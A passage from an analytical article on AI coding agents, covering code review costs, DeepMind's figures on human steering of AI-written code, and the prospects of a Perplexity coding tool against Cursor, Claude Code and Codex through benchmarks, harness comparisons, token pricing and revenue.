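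This weakens the case for reading everything, but a reader can be useful without being better than the checks, by finding some of the faults they miss. Tests are good at confirming that old behaviour still works, and people are better at noticing that a change solves the wrong problem. An AI reviewer may find some of these faults for much less money. If it found three of the five remaining faults, human readers would have two left to find, and at a 60% success rate each would cost about $28,000 to find. That assumes the AI reviewer and the human miss faults independently. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may well accept the agent's misunderstanding.

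A company also has to know how good its checks are before it can decide to rely on them. Reading a random sample of changes is a poor way to find out, because if 1,000 changes contain five faults, most random samples of 100 will contain none. It would be more informative to plant faults and count how many the checks catch, which programmers call mutation testing. But planted faults tend to be simple, like a reversed comparison, so catching them is little evidence that the checks would catch a misread request.

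Reading code also keeps engineers familiar with the system, a benefit the arithmetic does not include. They need that familiarity when an agent cannot repair a fault. Lopopolo's team addressed this need by keeping its design notes and plans in the repository, where agents could find them, and by having agents do the repairs. This approach is reasonable as long as the agents succeed.

### Google DeepMind's figures

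Google, which has its own frontier models, still had human developers review its AI-written code in April 2026, when AI wrote 75% of the company's new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to a Russian summary of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

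The two percentages are compatible because a person can direct a change without typing any of it. The 88% also appears to be what remains after subtracting the pull requests that DeepMind handed entirely to agents, which made up 11.9% in September. If so, it reflects what engineers chose to delegate, and agents might have made some of the other changes just as well without an engineer's direction. People checked all changes before release, including those that agents had made alone.

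The share that agents handled alone was growing quickly from a low base of 7.5% in April. By the end of December 2026, the deadline in Yarats's message, it would reach about 14.5% if it kept adding the same number of percentage points each month, or about 16% if it kept growing at the same monthly rate. DeepMind's engineers were still steering or contributing to roughly seven changes in eight, even though they had some of the best models available and good reason to save their own time. They may be more cautious than Perplexity's engineers, and they work on larger systems.

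## Whether a coding tool from Perplexity could compete: benchmarks, surveys and sales

To rival Cursor and Claude Code, a public version of Teammate would have to persuade other companies' engineers to pay for it. Business Insider reported that Teammate is model-agnostic, which might help. That would distinguish it from Claude Code and Codex, but hardly from Cursor. By September 2025, Cursor offered 33 models from several makers and could choose among them automatically, according to Contrary Research.

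### The case for several models

Perplexity's main evidence for using several models comes from its business customers. In January 2025, two models handled more than 90% of their tasks. By December, no model handled more than 25%, executives told reporters at a briefing that VentureBeat attended. They also said that a new frontier model had appeared every 17.5 days on average in 2025, and that models were specialising. Perplexity's founders had expected roughly the opposite in 2022, when they thought models would become interchangeable.

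The executives acknowledged that part of the shift came from Perplexity's own routing, the software that picks a model for each task. The data therefore partly reflect Perplexity's choices, not its customers'. The data also cover every kind of office work. A company whose marketers write with Gemini and whose engineers code with Claude needs two models, but its engineers may need only one. The executives argued that an engineering team would do worse with Gemini than with Claude, which supports the case for Claude Code more than the case for a coding tool that works with any model.

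Srinivas returned to the subject in a June 2026 interview on the podcast 20VC. The episode page, *Aravind Srinivas* (2026), lists "The Most Important Insight in AI: The Model Is NOT The Product" among the topics. The wording may be the show's, but it closely matches what he told Goldman in February. The slogan could be right even if models stop specialising, since customers would still pay for good connections, memory and permissions. But Jones (2026), in *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent*, points out that a service for switching between models loses its purpose if the models become commodities. Such a service could still save customers money by always choosing the cheapest model, though competitors could easily copy that.

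For now, models differ even within technical work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate scores for some subjects. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. A model-agnostic tool could send a difficult algorithm to one model and ordinary programming to another, but this would probably help only occasionally, because most programming involves little hard mathematics.

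Switching models over time may be more useful, because the leader changes often. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index in October, with models from Anthropic and Google just behind. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October, overtook GPT-6 Astra on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. By then Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

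The gaps in coding can be larger. On FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of Cognition's test of whether a patch is good enough to merge, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, which means it spent longer reasoning. A team that used only Codex in early November would have missed a real improvement, but it could have got Fable 5.2 by subscribing to Claude Code for a month. Perplexity would save its customers the trouble of running two tools, which is probably not worth a large premium.

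### Two models that tie on benchmarks

It is also hard to know which model to switch to. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. No model met that standard on any task.

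A month earlier, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored 65% on this kind of work, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's next release did much better, while OpenAI's did no better, so a team choosing by the index would have missed the change.

The October version had only 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, so the result provides little direct evidence about programming. But it fits what some users reported. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and says feedback was mostly negative.

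These results support offering several models, but they also make automatic routing harder. A router that relied on public benchmarks would rate these two models equally. Perplexity would have to compare them on its customers' work, for instance by recording which pull requests engineers accepted and which they later had to repair. It already has an advantage because it sees many models' results across its products, but Cursor has similar data and far more of it from programmers.

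### How much the harness matters

If the best model keeps changing, the harness might be the more lasting product. Researchers can estimate the harness's contribution by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness, then comparing how much the results vary in each case.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because agents' results vary from run to run. No harness was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run, while changing the model changed 26%.

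Other tests found larger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with each of three models, and the Hermes Agent harness had the highest average with all three. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the benchmark found a 27.4-point effect from the harness, nearly as large as the 29.4-point effect from the model. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, where the model mattered much more than the harness.

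| Test | Same model, different harnesses | Same harness, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han: tasks whose outcome changed | 13% | 26% |
| *Agents' Last Exam*: range of scores | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench*: range of scores | 27.4 points | 29.4 points |

Part of the difference between these results comes from how well researchers connect each harness to the test. Liu and Han note that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A badly connected harness will score poorly with any model, but a company selling one would fix that before launch. For well-made products, the effect is probably a few points at most in most cases. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness for nine models, though the gap for Qwen was 39.2 points.

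Some models and harnesses work badly together. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A company that offers many models therefore has to test its harness with each one, and again after each update, while Anthropic can concentrate on its own models.

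Most of these tests involve single repairs, and the harness may matter more for the long jobs that Teammate was built for. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, so it soon ran out of room. One version of the harness kept the full conversation in order, and the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Leading models have much larger windows, but long jobs fill those too. Perplexity has worked on this problem in Computer, with memory and sandboxes that can pause and resume.

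A harness can also change what a job costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a small Chinese model, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in results. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. An efficient harness would therefore help Perplexity most if the company used cheaper models.

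### Whether labs gain from building both parts

Anthropic and OpenAI can train a model in the same harness their customers will use. The model can then learn the exact names and formats of that harness's tools, which ought to make it less reliable in a competitor's product. Liu and Han cite some evidence for this, a study in which models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

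The leading commercial models seem to keep their performance much better when moved to another harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three runs in its own harness, Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was ahead by about two points, and the true lead was probably between zero and four. *Harness-Bench* found that three OpenAI models did about two points worse in OpenAI's Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

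*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on longer AI research tasks, in their makers' harnesses and in the model-agnostic OpenCode. The makers' harnesses raised the average score by only 0.005 and 0.009 more than OpenCode did. The ranking of the study's three models was the same in every harness.

Perplexity would therefore lose little quality by not training its own frontier model. But these results weaken the case for buying its tool, because OpenCode is open source and does about as well. Mini-SWE-agent does nearly as well and gives the model only one tool. Perplexity would need to charge less or offer an advantage these benchmarks don't measure, such as memory, monitoring or connections to a company's systems.

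### What a job costs

Competing on price would be difficult for Perplexity. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, although Astra's price applies only to inputs below 272,000 tokens. At these prices, a job with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $18, of which $16 is for input.

Running an agent rarely costs the full input price. The provider caches (stores) text it has already processed, such as the resent conversation, and charges much less to reuse it. Liu and Han found that nearly all the input tokens in their runs came from the cache. The table shows the same job without caching and with 90% of the input cached. It uses the prices that Franzen and Mynavi News report, including Anthropic's extra charge for storing new input for five minutes, and assumes that each request stays below Astra's size limit.

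| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Job without caching | Job with 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $18.00 | $4.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $18.00 | $4.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $9.00 | $2.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.50 | $1.08 |

OpenAI's $20-a-month plan includes GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's article, and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* confirms that it also includes Codex. Five jobs with caching would cost $21.60 at list prices, so a subscriber who runs at least five such jobs a month pays less than list price, while a lighter user may pay more than the tokens would have cost. OpenAI limits use, so a heavy user will eventually have to upgrade or wait.

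An engineer who gives an agent five such jobs a day, 20 days a month, would use $432 worth of GPT-6.2 Astra a month. If Perplexity charged that engineer $200, the price of its Max plan, it would lose money at list prices with any model in the table except Sol, which would cost $108. Perplexity may have negotiated discounts, and it can limit use with credits, as it already does. But it still has to pay the labs' margin on top of their computing costs, which the labs don't have to do when they sell their own tools.

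The labs are willing to use this advantage. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, partly because of discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. But price competition helps Perplexity when it lowers the prices that outside developers pay. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut those prices by 20% for their top models in November.

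Choosing between models can save more than any of these discounts. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its High setting averaged $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for nearly the same score. At Max, Fable averaged $44.70 and scored worse than at the next setting down. In OpenAI's results for the same test, Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, with both at their highest setting.

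A router that learned these patterns could therefore pay for itself. But the cheaper option in each example comes from the same company as the expensive one, which is a problem for Perplexity. Claude Code already lets a cheaper Claude model consult Fable when it gets stuck, so customers don't need a model-agnostic tool to save money this way. They need one only when a different company offers the best value, which happens fairly often with open models. Perplexity runs some Chinese open models in its own American data centres, according to VentureBeat, so it wouldn't have to pay a competitor to use them.

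### When a supplier is also a competitor

A lab can also refuse to sell access to its models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude 3 models that Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, relied on. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the company got less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

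Windsurf was model-agnostic, so it kept running with other companies' models and some Claude capacity from outside providers. But the other models did not replace Claude, which many programmers wanted most. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Claude returned in July, after Cognition bought the company.

Perplexity's risk of losing access to Claude is probably smaller than Windsurf's was, because no competing lab is known to be buying it. Cursor competes with Claude Code, but it still offered Claude in September 2025, seven months after Claude Code's launch. Anthropic also earns a lot from selling models to other companies. Claude Code brought in less than a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $65 billion in July 2026, based on the figures in Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

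VentureBeat reports that Srinivas was not worried. He said that Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on the launch of Computer, and that model makers benefit when other companies build their models into larger products. But Computer was a general agent with few paying users then, while a successful coding tool would compete for the labs' most valuable customers. Perplexity's agreement with Microsoft gives it a second route to Claude and OpenAI's models, which might limit the harm if a lab cut off direct access. A lab could also hurt Perplexity without cutting it off, for example by giving its own tool new models a few weeks early.

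### Users, revenue and market share

The figures for the three leading tools measure different things, so the tools are hard to rank. Cursor's revenue doubled in three months to more than $2 billion a year in February 2026, according to Techzine's *Jaaromzet AI-codeerhulp Cursor bereikt 2 miljard dollar*, which cites a Bloomberg report based on one insider. About 60% of that revenue came from businesses. *L'assistant IA de codage Cursor franchit les 2 milliards de dollars* notes that the report appeared just after viral posts claimed that Cursor was losing developers to Claude Code.

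Claude Code's annualised revenue was only slightly larger in February, at about $2.5 billion. Huxiu reports that it passed $6 billion by the end of March and $14 billion in June. Growth then slowed. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that the data company TickerTrends estimated it at $15.1 billion on 10 August, up only 5.2% in four weeks.

OpenAI's Codex grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million by early June, about 20% of whom were not developers, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). In August the head of Codex announced 20 million users. That figure probably includes people who use OpenAI's agents for office work, since internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for its coding and work agents combined.

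| Tool | Latest figure | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | More than $2 billion in annualised revenue, February 2026 | What Cursor paid for models, and everything since SpaceX bought it |
| Claude Code | About $15.1 billion in annualised revenue, August 2026 | The number of users, and the cost of serving them |
| Codex | 20 million weekly users, August 2026 | Revenue, and how many users write software |

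TickerTrends put Codex's growth at 20.8% over the same four weeks, although the announced number of users doubled between July and late August. The two figures may measure different things. If TickerTrends tracks spending, many of the new users were paying little or nothing.

Market share is even harder to interpret. A PitchBook analyst note (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding, which could be a share of spending, developers or code. Someone who uses both Cursor and Claude Code might count towards either. The note pairs the share with revenue of $2.5 billion, so it probably describes the market in early 2026, before most of Codex's growth. Contrary Research's profile of Cursor says that 95% of engineering teams choose it in side-by-side evaluations, but teams that arrange such evaluations are already considering Cursor, and their choice may not last. A survey that asks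 a random sample of developers what they used last week would be better evidence than either figure.

Even with these gaps, Perplexity clearly has much less revenue than Cursor or Claude Code. In November, Srinivas announced $1 billion in annualised revenue across all of Perplexity's products, half of what Cursor had reported nine months earlier and about a fifteenth of the August estimate for Claude Code.

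Perplexity could build a worthwhile business without millions of users. According to the Hindustan Times article, a few large customers, and the heaviest users within them, account for much of the labs' revenue from agents. Those users are nearly always software engineers, and many have begun to switch to cheaper models. They are the natural market for a model-agnostic tool, but also the most expensive customers to serve at a fixed monthly price.

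Large companies also tend to buy through salespeople, and Perplexity had only five people selling to businesses in February 2026, according to VentureBeat. Executives said that people at 92% of the Fortune 500 already use Perplexity, though often through personal accounts. People who use it to search the web may mention it to colleagues, but a head of engineering will want to know how well the coding tool works on a large codebase.

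There may still be room for a late entrant. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026), in *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, estimate that AI coding has reached only about 1% of its potential market. The number is plainly a guess, and they work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that gains if others believe it. Still, Codex went from a distant second to a serious rival in about six months, though it had OpenAI's models, ChatGPT's users and a large advertising budget, none of which Perplexity can match.

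### The example of Claude Code

Claude Code is the most encouraging precedent for Teammate, because it also began as an internal tool. Boris Cherny, who created it, has said he started with a prototype in September 2024, soon after joining Anthropic. His colleagues got a usable version that November, and about half of Anthropic's engineers were using it within five days. Anthropic debated whether to keep it as a private advantage, then released it in February 2025.

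The early use at Anthropic was informative because the engineers chose the tool. Second-hand accounts of Perplexity's documents do not establish whether its engineers chose Teammate or had to use it, and the company has made coding tools compulsory before. Even voluntary use would be only moderate evidence that Teammate could compete, since an internal tool can rely on systems and habits that other companies lack. Many companies have built tools that their own engineers liked but no one else wanted, though these rarely become well known.

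Claude Code also benefited from coming out when few agents could carry out a whole task from the terminal, so engineers who tried it could immediately see a difference. A tool from Perplexity would have to impress people who already use Claude Code or Codex every day.

Anthropic also pays much less to use its own tool. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026. Anthropic doesn't actually pay most of that amount, because its real cost is the computing power. If Perplexity's engineers used Claude as heavily through Teammate, Perplexity would owe Anthropic most of the customer price, and its AI bill could exceed its payroll.

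Anthropic can use what it learns from its engineers' heavy use of the tool to improve both its harness and the next Claude model. Perplexity can improve its harness in the same way and further train open models, as it has done for search, but it cannot retrain Claude or GPT. If its engineers found that one of those models kept misinterpreting a certain kind of request, they would have to change the harness to work around the fault until the model's maker fixed it.
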